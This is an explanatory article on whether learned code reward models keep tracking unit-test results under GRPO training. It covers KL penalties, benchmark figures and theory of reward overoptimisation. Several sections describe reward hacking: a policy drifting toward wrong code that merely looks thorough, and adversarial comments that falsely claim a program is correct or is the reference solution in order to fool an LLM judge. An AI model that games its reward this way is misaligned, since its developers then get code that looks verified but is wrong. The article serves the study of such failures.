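# Do learned code rewards keep tracking test results when a model is trained to maximise them?

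## What is a learned code reward, and why use one instead of running the code?

A learned code reward is a model that reads a program and predicts, without running it, whether the program would pass its tests. Developers use these models to pick the best of several programs a language model has written. They also use them to score attempts in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The usual alternative is to run each program on unit tests, small checks that call the code with a known input and compare the result with the expected output.

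One small coding task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers, or None if there isn't one. Here are two solutions in Python.

```python
def second_a(xs):
    s = sorted(set(xs))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None

def second_b(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

The first program is correct. The second leaves duplicates in the list, so for [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3. Both programs pass a test on [1, 2, 3], so a test-based reward gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second only if the tests include a case like [5, 5, 3]. A learned code reward needs no tests because it scores each program from the task description and the program's text. It might give the first program 0.9 and the second 0.7, but the difference may have little to do with the missing `set`.

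### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over programs for a given task. Researchers often train it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which is now widely used for code.

One round goes like this. The policy samples a group of programs for the same task, and the reward scores each of them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage:

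Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

An update raises the probability of tokens in programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in programs with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in any one update. The next round starts from the updated policy.

Suppose four programs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and only those at 0.9 and 0.6 are correct. The average is 0.6, and the advantages are about 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The update has no information about correctness beyond these scores, so it reinforces the correct program at 0.9 but not the one at 0.6, and makes the wrong program at 0.7 somewhat more likely.

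Round after round, the policy drifts away from where it started. The standard measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one. For a task x,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over programs y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

If the trained policy no longer writes programs that together had half the probability before training, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, each remaining program is twice as likely as before and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping the two policies generally gives a different number.

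A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the objective, so that a gain in reward has to pay for the drift it causes. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. In PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, the penalty is the standard guard against pushing a reward model too far. Its effect has an exact form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

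π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the group above, a wrong program scores 0.7 and a correct one scores 0.6. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong program against the correct one by e, about 2.7. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.02 raises that factor to about 148, even though the ranking error is the same.

Some recent recipes drop the term. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves it out "for simplicity and memory saving", since the penalty requires a second copy of the model to compare against, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it in training that checks mathematical answers by rule. Omitting it seems reasonable when the reward is an exact check, but it is riskier with a learned reward.

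### How developers build one

Building a learned code reward still requires running tests, but this happens before the reward is used. Developers choose tasks with trustworthy tests and have a language model write many programs for each task. They run the programs and label each one correct if it passes every test and wrong if it fails any. A second language model then learns to predict these labels from the text alone. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects its programs from a policy being trained on test results, so the programs vary widely in quality.

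One way to fit it is pairwise, with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let q be the task, c⁺ a correct program, c⁻ a wrong one, and s(q, c) the score that the reward model assigns. The model sets the probability that c⁺ beats c⁻ to

P(c⁺ ≻ c⁻ | q) = σ(s(q, c⁺) − s(q, c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimises the average of

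−log σ(s(q, c⁺) − s(q, c⁻))

over all the pairs. When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. When the correct program leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 from such a model means little until one knows what other programs for the same task scored.

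The other way is to train a yes/no classifier. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, show a language model a coding agent's whole attempt at a repair and train it to answer with a single token, YES or NO. The score comes from the log-probabilities l of those two tokens:

score = exp(l_YES) / (exp(l_YES) + exp(l_NO))

If the model puts probability 0.63 on YES and 0.27 on NO, the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7. Each program has its own label, so it doesn't have to be paired with another program, and the score at least has the form of a probability. Lambert calls models trained on such labels outcome reward models.

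Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-World* that a bare yes or no is hard to interpret and can be unreliable when attempts are long and noisy. Their reward model reads the tests and a reference fix, then writes a predicted test report before giving a verdict. This avoids running the tests, but someone still has to write them.

In all of these designs the labels come from tests, so mistakes in the tests carry over to the reward model. For example, if no test for the small task above contains a repeated value, `second_b` is labelled correct in the training data.

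### The case for not running the code

Good tests are scarce. Many come from programming contests, and the collections are small. Zhu and colleagues count 13,000 problems in one well-known set and 25,000 in another. Language models can write problems and tests by the hundred thousand, but the tests are often poor. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had people review model-written unit tests and found substantial gaps in correctness and completeness. Poor tests also seem to make training less effective. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on test results from two collections, it averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks after training with verified tests and 33.5% after training with model-written ones. The problems differed too, so the tests may not account for the whole gap. A learned reward offers a way around the shortage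 of good tests, because a model fitted on a small collection with good tests can score programs for problems that have none.

Human-written tests also have faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in which an agent must fix a problem reported on GitHub and hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI systems looked for faulty tests, and a fault counted only if they could demonstrate it, for instance by writing a reasonable fix that the test rejected. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. One such test relied on a private method not mentioned in the problem report. On the tasks that remained after the audit, 26.1% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

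Learned rewards can inherit errors from faulty tests because they are trained on the same labels. Shum and colleagues expect them to be less tied to one specific patch, and a model fitted across thousands of tasks may well smooth over the quirks of a single test. But an error that recurs across tasks will recur in the model's scores. Zhang and colleagues instead repaired or removed the faulty tasks. Their policies then scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than policies trained on an equal number of the original tasks at matched difficulty. Better tests are therefore an alternative to learned rewards, as well as a source of better labels for training them.

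Getting code to run can also be difficult. A contest program needs little more than an interpreter, but a repository needs particular versions of its dependencies and build tools, usually packed into a container. Sun and colleagues describe storing and distributing large numbers of containers as a serious burden for academic groups. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), about 2% of the environments built automatically for real code changes worked at first, and about 8% worked after experts stepped in.

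That figure is already out of date. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that installs dependencies and compiles projects in many languages, succeeding on 78% of repositories. But of 1,200 candidate tasks in Python, 693 passed a check of the task description, 528 of those built, and only 100 had tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. The claim that real code cannot be run is therefore much weaker than it was a year ago, though the claim that it seldom comes with a usable test has held up better.

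*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) adds that code with no outside dependencies is very rare in practice, so a policy trained only on self-contained programs learns from an unrepresentative sample. It also notes that developers care about readability, security and memory use, which an ordinary pass or fail result does not measure.

Of the reasons to use a learned reward, speed needs the most care, because the saving depends on the setting. Zhu and colleagues compared their reward model with a method that writes its own tests and runs them, using 467 contest problems with eight candidate programs each. The reward model took 0.31 seconds per problem and the other method took 3.20, but about two thirds of that longer time went on writing the tests. Where tests already exist, running them takes 517 seconds in total and scoring with the reward model takes 146, so the reward model is about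 three and a half times faster instead of ten. The saving can shrink further during training, because the policy has to generate the programs either way. In an experiment with short programs, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) replaced test execution with static checking, which automatically inspects code for defects, and the time per attempt fell by 9.4%, from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. A saving of that size would not justify using a less reliable reward. The saving should be larger for large repositories with slow test suites.

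The last reason is that a pass/fail score provides no training signal when every program in a group gets the same result. If they all fail or all pass, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that task. In three GRPO runs by Zhang and colleagues, 2,365 of 3,840 groups contained a mixture of passes and failures, so the other 38% contributed nothing to the update.

A learned reward rarely gives two different programs exactly the same score, so nearly every group produces an update, though the update may not be useful. Four wrong programs that score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 receive advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation however small it is. This helps the policy if the program at 0.13 really is closer to a solution, since tests would have provided no signal. But if that program scored higher because of tidier variable names, the update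 pushes the policy towards tidy names just as strongly. A reward model trained only on pairs of one correct and one wrong program was not directly trained to rank wrong programs against each other.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends running the code wherever usable tests exist. It would keep learned scores for secondary goals, such as the quality of the reasoning, and for targets that cannot run, such as the next few lines of a half-written file. This is sound advice where usable tests exist, but learned rewards are attractive mostly for tasks that lack them.

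### Measuring how good a reward is

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use or test a reward. It samples N programs and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In the group of four above, with correct programs at 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2, best-of-4 picks the program at 0.9, which is correct, so the reward is perfect by this measure.

AUROC is a stricter measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. The group contains four pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. The correct program at 0.9 scores above both incorrect ones, and the correct program at 0.6 scores above the incorrect one at 0.2 but below the one at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75.

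Best-of-N depends only on which program scores highest, whereas GRPO uses every score in the group, so a reward model that works well for best-of-N may still fail in GRPO training. Shum and colleagues found two reward models that gave nearly identical best-of-N gains but differed by 0.095 in AUROC, and training on the one with the lower AUROC broke down.

AUROC can also be misleading, because researchers often compute it over programs pooled from many tasks, as Shum and colleagues do with 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. A reward model can do fairly well on such a pool simply by giving high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones. That ability doesn't help in GRPO, which compares programs only within a task.

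A learned reward is well calibrated if its scores match how often programs are correct. Of the programs that score about 0.9, for example, about 90% should be correct. If only 60% are, as in an example from Shum and colleagues, the reward is overconfident. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch. Programs are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct programs, with more weight given to bins that contain more programs.

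A reward can rank programs well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but a program that should score 0.9 now gets 0.45. This does no harm under GRPO, which cancels the change when it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO doesn't cancel errors that affect some programs more than others. If the reward model overrates programs written in a certain style, their scores stay too high relative to the rest of the group, and the update favours them more than it should.

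### Two readings of the question

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether learned or test-based. To check the proxy, researchers need a gold reward, an independent measure of quality that the policy does not train on, typically a set of held-back tests. Fixed-data agreement is how well the two rewards match on programs collected before the policy trained on that proxy. Published AUROC and calibration figures usually describe this agreement.

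After a few hundred training updates, the policy may write code that looks unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and it writes that code because similar code scored well earlier. Asking whether the learned reward still agrees with test results under those conditions can mean two different things.

On the first reading, the question is whether the learned reward still ranks the policy's own programs accurately as the policy trains. To test this, one would sample programs from the policy at several points during training, score them with the learned reward, run them on the gold tests, and check whether AUROC falls over time. On the second reading, the question is whether training on the learned reward still improves the policy, which only requires running the gold tests on the policy's programs before and after training.

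The two readings can have different answers. In the group of four, the reward misorders one pair and the update reinforces a wrong program, but the advantages of the two correct programs add up to 1.18 and those of the two wrong ones to −1.18, so the update favours correct code overall. A policy could keep improving for some time while the reward's ranking steadily gets worse. A reward may also separate correct from wrong programs perfectly, yet training may not improve the policy because the task is so hard that no group ever contains a correct program. A higher benchmark score after training therefore answers the second reading for that run, but not the first.

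## How well do learned code rewards match test results on fixed data?

Learned code rewards track correctness on programs collected in advance. The best of them scores a correct program above a wrong one more than nine times in ten. The rewards match test results less well when the wrong program is nearly right, when they rank many programs, and when the code comes from a source unlike their training data.

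### Choosing between two programs

The broadest measurement comes from Paul and colleagues, whose Themis project produced a benchmark and a family of reward models. The benchmark holds 8,866 pairs of programs in eight languages. Each pair has a better and a worse program for the same task, judged on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better program higher, so random guessing would get 50% right on average.

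Paul and colleagues ran more than 50 reward models on these pairs. They also trained their own, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on over 350,000 pairs. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with two added terms. One trains the model to predict the text of the better program, and the other penalises the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps scores near zero. Without these terms, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy falls from 89.8% to 87.2%.

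The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the Themis models, for CodeScaler, and for Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model.

| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
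| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |

CodeScaler's accuracy on correctness is close to the AUROC of 0.879 that Zhu and colleagues report for it. Both figures measure the share of pairs ordered correctly, though on different programs. Its accuracy is 14 to 26 points lower on criteria other than correctness. The last row of the table suggests that this is because a reward for correctness carries little information about other qualities, such as speed. In that row, the Themis model trains on correctness pairs alone and loses just as much.

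The full Themis models avoid that drop, but their lead is probably smaller on unfamiliar code. Most of the readability pairs come from GitHub commits, mined in the same way as much of the training data but from different repositories and later dates. Themis-RM-32B scores 90.2% on the pairs from those commits. On 128 maintainability pairs from a different source, it scores 59.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

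The correctness score is also an average over very different datasets. In one of them, people inserted bugs into correct solutions, and both Themis-RM-32B and CodeScaler-8B pick the right program at least 99% of the time. On bug fixes from GitHub, Themis-RM-32B scores 93.2% and CodeScaler-8B scores 75.9%. The GitHub labels required several language models to agree that a commit fixed a bug, and were not based on tests.

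The hardest dataset contains wrong programs that pass most of their tests but not all. Themis-RM-32B gets 33 of its 37 pairs right, Themis-RM-8B gets 23, and CodeScaler-8B gets 16, which is no better than chance. Thirty-seven pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and too few to change the overall correctness score much, because the benchmark has about 4,800 correctness pairs. Getting all 37 right would have raised CodeScaler-8B's score only from 87.4% to 87.9%.

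### Ranking many programs for one task

GRPO compares a group of programs for the same task, so how well a reward model ranks lists of programs is more informative than how well it ranks pairs. Paul and colleagues collected 40 model-written solutions to each contest problem in a set, ran them all, and compared the results with the reward models' scores. They report how well each model ranks fully correct solutions in its top ten (Hits@10) and how closely its ranking of all 40 matches the test results (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation).

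Themis-RM-32B scores 97% to 99% on the top-ten measure, depending on the programming language, but its median rank correlation is 0.50 to 0.54. CodeScaler-8B scores 95% to 96%, with correlations of about 0.44. These models are good at finding a correct program, which is enough for best-of-N selection, but only moderately good at ranking the rest.

Accuracy on pairs predicts accuracy on lists poorly. Athene-RM-70B slightly beats CodeScaler-8B on correctness pairs, but its top-ten figure is only between 25% and 29%. In C++ and Java, its ordering has almost no relation to the test results.

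In a more direct test, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (*Aletheia*, 2026) trained 21 verifiers, which are reward models that read several programs and select one as the best. Each verifier chose among 16 solutions to each of 1,055 contest problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing by running the code solved 26.2%. The best verifier solved 24.8% without running any code, which is 87% of the improvement that running the code gave over random choice.

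Thirty-seven pairs of verifiers had a statistically clear winner, while others were too similar to separate. Correctness accuracy on the Themis benchmark predicted the winner in 70% of these 37 pairs, and accuracy at picking the one correct program from a list of two to five predicted it in 95%. The lists had an advantage because they contain contest code, similar to the code for the 1,055 problems, while the Themis pairs are more varied.

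### Predicting other results of a run

Some models predict what happens when code runs, rather than whether it is correct. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, score unit tests instead of programs. Their model reads a source file, its existing tests and one proposed new test, and answers three yes/no questions:

- Will the enlarged test suite compile and run?
- Will the new test increase the share of source lines that the tests execute?
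- Will it increase the mutation kill rate, which is the share of small, deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch?

Bruches and colleagues ran more than 22,000 samples in Java, Python and Go to get labels. Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, has an average F1 score of 0.69 on validation data, compared with 0.59 before any training on the task. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.) The trained model averages 0.58 on newer code with tests written by six other language models.

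A 22-billion-parameter version of the reward model scored all the samples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days. But the figures in Bruches and colleagues' paper don't support their conclusion that the model can replace real test runs without losing accuracy. For each language model, they compare the predicted and measured shares of its tests that were correct and improved the suite. For GPT-5, the overall shares are close, at 33% predicted and 36% measured, because errors in different programming languages offset each other. The reward model predicts 41% for Go, where the measured share is 67%, and 27% for Java, where it is 7%. They also did not test the model as a reward in reinforcement learning.

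Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, predict quantities such as memory use. For Python solutions to programming problems, their model's predictions have a rank correlation above 0.9 with measured peak memory. Like a pooled AUROC, that figure can partly reflect differences between problems. The correlation is much lower among solutions to the same problem, exceeding 0.54 for only a little over half of the problems. This is partly because solutions to one problem sometimes use almost the same amount of memory, which leaves little to rank. The within-problem correlation is still the relevant one for GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem.

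Another approach is to train a model to predict what code will do when it runs. *CWM* (2025) introduces Meta's Code World Model, which is trained on execution traces, line-by-line records of how a program's variables change. It can write out a predicted trace for code that nobody has run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) discusses an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version. Adding Python traces to its training raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but didn't make it better at repairing real repositories (18.6% success without traces, 18.4% with them). Language models can therefore learn a good deal about execution from text, but these functions were only 3 to 13 lines long, and the model still got about a quarter of the outputs wrong.

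### What the figures leave out

#### Errors in the tests

An accuracy figure is only as reliable as its labels. *AetherCode* (2025) treats a test suite as a classifier, rated by the share of correct programs it passes and the share of wrong programs it rejects. Both are usually below 100%. In a sample of problems from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), an average of 8.27% of wrong programs passed every test. Adding generated tests cut this to 2.11%, but on 134 of 257 problems the new tests also failed some solutions previously accepted as correct.

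When tests pass a small share of wrong programs, the resulting "correct" labels are less reliable on hard tasks, where fewer programs are correct. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, of which 10 are correct, and the tests pass all 10 correct programs and 8.27% of the 90 wrong ones. About seven wrong programs then pass, so more than 40% of the programs labelled correct are wrong. If the tests pass only 2.11% of the wrong programs, the figure is about 16%.

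Public benchmarks and contests have the same problem. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem grew. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that 4,013 submissions accepted by the contest site AtCoder gave a wrong answer or crashed on at least one set of tests when re-examined, though this count was taken before any check for false alarms. About half of the Themis correctness pairs come from a dataset built from AtCoder and one other contest site, so some of those pairs may be mislabelled too.

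Label errors can make a reward model look better or worse than it is. A model trained on labels from tests without repeated values may rate `second_b` as correct, and an evaluation that uses similar tests would count that mistake as a success.

#### Where the programs come from

People wrote nearly all the programs in the Themis correctness pairs, whereas a reward used in training scores a language model's code. The 40-solution lists are closer to that use, but their programs come from a fixed set of open models.

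Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers on programs by models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them on programs by larger models from the same families. Their best 14-billion-parameter verifier picked the correct program from 88.0% of lists by the smaller models and 83.7% of lists by the larger ones, where guessing gives 32.1%. The loss is modest, but the larger models had at most 70 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the result is limited evidence about code from a frontier model.

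#### Near misses

Near misses reduce the same verifier's accuracy much more. In its training data and in the standard test, wrong programs pass at most half of their tests. On lists where wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of their tests, the verifier's accuracy falls to 66.8%, and the rank correlation between its ordering and the test results drops from 0.60 to 0.31.

An average over mostly easy comparisons hides this weakness, which probably matters more as training goes on. As a policy improves, it is likely to make fewer gross errors, so that more of its wrong programs are close to correct.

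#### Programs written to please the scorer

The programs in an ordinary benchmark were not written to get a high score from the reward model under test. The adversarial test that Paul and colleagues use partly fills this gap. It comes from Venkatkrishna and colleagues, who tried twelve ways of misleading a language model that judges code and kept the six that worked best, none of which changes what the program does. Three make a wrong program look better by adding text that claims it is correct, that an experienced developer wrote it, or that it is the contest's reference solution. The other three make a correct program look worse, for example by adding comments that describe errors it doesn't contain.

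Themis-RM-32B still scores the correct program higher in 81% to 83% of the edited pairs, depending on the language. Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B both do so in 72% to 75%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, falls from 87.3% on ordinary correctness pairs to about 57% on the edited ones. Size and training on code both seem to help, but even the strongest of these models scores the wrong program higher in almost one pair in five.

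The test shows whether a few known tricks can sway a reward model, but not how accurate the model would stay while a policy trains against it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the edits in advance, by their effect on other language models. A policy in training instead repeats whatever raises its score from the particular reward model it trains on, and that could be a coding habit that nobody thought to test.

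The adversarial test does little to address the other gaps. Its programs come from the same small models as the verifiers' training data. Its wrong programs are easy ones that pass at most half of their tests, so it never pairs a flattering comment with a program that is almost correct. Its labels are better than most because Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests reject more than 90% of known wrong solutions, but those tests could still accept almost one in ten wrong solutions.

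## Why can a reward that ranks well on fixed data fail once a policy maximises it?

Training a policy to maximise a reward changes which programs the reward has to score, and favours those it scores too highly. A scoring error on one program in fifty barely lowers a benchmark result, but if that program gets the highest score, a policy trained hard enough to maximise the reward will write almost only that program.

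### How maximisation reshapes the policy

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty follows in a few steps. For a single task, with x left out of the notation, training looks for probabilities π(y), adding up to 1, that maximise the average score minus the penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one program to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore equal the same number c for every program:

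r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β = c

Solving for π(y), and writing k for 1/β, gives the best policy:

π_k(y) = π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is known as exponential tilting, and k measures the optimisation pressure. At k = 0 the policy stays where it was, and a weaker penalty means a larger k. If scores are bounded, the tilted policy approaches full maximisation as k grows, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. True quality appears nowhere in the formula.

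Differentiating it shows what a little more pressure does. For any quantity f that varies between programs,

d/dk (mean of f) = Cov(f, r)

where the covariance is taken over the programs that the current policy writes. If f is the score itself, the right-hand side is a variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls as pressure rises. If f is true quality, the average improves only while quality and score still rise and fall together among the policy's present programs. A correlation measured on the starting policy's programs guarantees improvement only for the first small step.

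The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but the policy may behave differently along the way. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the starting policy gives a second-rate answer twice the probability of the best one and spreads the rest over worthless answers. Under ordinary policy-gradient training, the average reward rises throughout the early phase, but the second-rate answer's lead over the best one grows until the best one is exponentially rare. So even a reward without errors can make the best answer less likely for a time.

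### Three programs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs that is easy to adapt to code. Suppose a policy can write three programs for a task, and a program's true quality is the share of held-back tests it passes.

- Program A handles nearly everything. Its true quality is 0.9 and its score is 0.62.
- Program B forgets about duplicates. Its true quality is 0.6 and its score is 0.48.
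- Program C uses the wrong method but surrounds it with input checks and error handling. Its true quality is 0.4 and its score is 0.64.

The starting policy writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The score is 60% true quality and 40% apparent thoroughness, which has nothing to do with quality. C looks very thorough.

Gans proves that average quality falls to 0.4 as the penalty approaches zero. The table applies the tilting formula to intermediate pressures. "Pairs in the right order" is how often the better program has the higher score when two different programs are drawn from the policy at that pressure.

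| Pressure k | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean true quality | Mean proxy | Pairs in the right order | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 | 92% | 0 |
| 20 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.857 | 0.613 | 48% | 0.47 |
| 29 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.862 | 0.619 | 19% | 0.60 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.650 | 0.630 | 0% | 1.62 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.429 | 0.639 | 0% | 3.51 |

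At the start, the reward orders 92% of pairs correctly, about as many as Themis-RM-8B does on the correctness pairs described earlier. Average quality peaks near k = 29 and drops below its starting value at about k = 121. The average proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that number would miss the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fits curves to the same rise and fall in quality in real training runs.

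Ranking accuracy collapses much earlier than quality does. By k = 20 the reward orders fewer than half of the pairs correctly, yet the policy has improved greatly. The only pair the reward ranks correctly is A over B. Training on that ranking makes B rare, so most of the remaining pairs involve C, and the reward ranks those incorrectly.

Quality keeps rising for a while because the covariance weights each pair of programs by how much they differ in score and quality, whereas accuracy counts every pair equally. At k = 20, the pairs of A and B add 0.0020 to the covariance because those programs differ widely in both. The pairs involving C subtract only 0.0006, mainly because A and C have such similar scores.

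A fall in the reward's AUROC during training is weak evidence that training has begun to do harm, because the policy may only have stopped making the mistakes that the reward was good at detecting.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true reward under a starting policy, and it is hacked if optimising it leaves true reward lower than that policy achieved. In the example, the starting correlation is 0.88 and hacking begins at k = 121. Between k = 29 and k = 121, the policy is over-optimised but still better than before training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimisation in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on human preferences.

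GRPO can apply more pressure than you would expect from its settings, because it divides the scores by their standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is 0.07 at the start, so the effective pressure is about 14 times higher. The β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would give k = 25 on the raw scores, which is close to the best setting, but roughly k = 355 after the division, which is beyond the last row of the table.

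### Why a small average error permits a large loss

The reward in the example is fairly crude, but a much more accurate one can fail in the same way. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain worthless program once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward scores it 1 instead of 0. The reward scores every other program correctly, and the best of those has quality 0.9. The mean squared error over the starting policy's attempts is then 0.0001, which would count as excellent on any benchmark. But a policy that fully maximises this reward writes only the worthless program, so it achieves quality 0 instead of 0.9. Best-of-100 selection would pick that program about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 would pick it 63% of the time.

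Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theorem. They assume that a developer can sample from a starting policy and query an imperfect reward model, but never sees true quality. The reward model's error is its mean squared error on the starting policy's own outputs:

ε² = mean, over y drawn from π₀, of (r(y) − q(y))²

where q is true quality. They measure the loss, or regret, as the true quality of a good comparison policy π* minus that of the policy the developer ends up with. How large it can be depends on coverage, which is the average, over outputs from π*, of π*(y)/π₀(y). If π* writes only correct programs, in the same proportions as before, and these were 1% of what the starting policy wrote, the coverage number C is 100. A higher number means that the starting policy covers the good programs less well.

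Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of using the reward model, and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

With ε² at 0.0025 and C at 100, the regret is at least 0.125. An average squared error of 0.0025 allows an error of 0.5 on every program in the crucial 1%, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and no algorithm can correct an error it can't detect. The theorem therefore shows that success can't be inferred from ε² alone, but because it covers the worst case, it doesn't imply that a particular reward will fail.

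For best-of-N selection, their upper bound on the regret has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/N, because more samples make it more likely that a good program is among them. The second grows as √(N · ε²), because more samples also turn up more of the rare programs that the reward overrates. They tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with a small language model. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers. Choosing with either of the two largest reward models raised it by 12% to 13%.

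Regularisation can help because a policy's coverage number limits how much the error can grow. For any policy π,

mean error under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²)

so a penalty on C(π) directly limits the damage. The chi-squared divergence, in the form that Huang and colleagues use, equals ½(C(π) − 1), and they prove that penalising it achieves the best possible guarantee, up to constants. A KL penalty can fall short of that guarantee for every choice of β. It grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the policy writes a program. If a one-in-a-million program comes to take up the whole policy, the KL divergence is just 13.8, while C is 1,000,000.

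In the three-program example, the best average quality that a chi-squared penalty can reach is 0.878, only slightly higher than the 0.862 for a KL penalty. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method often showed no statistically significant advantage over best-of-N, and they suspect this is because quality on those tasks is all-or-nothing. Unit tests usually give all-or-nothing results too, so the two penalties may differ little for code.

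*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about rewards learned from a fixed dataset. When a policy simply maximises the learned reward, the paper's guarantee requires good data coverage of every policy that maximisation might produce. Discounting scores where the data are thin reduces this requirement to covering the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues add that a stronger starting correlation allows a weaker penalty. All of these guarantees depend on quantities that can be calculated only if true quality is known, so a developer can seldom work out how much regularisation is enough.

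### Why a perfect ranking can still teach slowly

A reward that always scores correct programs above wrong ones may still be of little use in training. If correct programs score 0.502 and wrong ones 0.500, AUROC is 1. But at k = 20, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct program by only e^0.04, or about 1.04, so the policy hardly changes.

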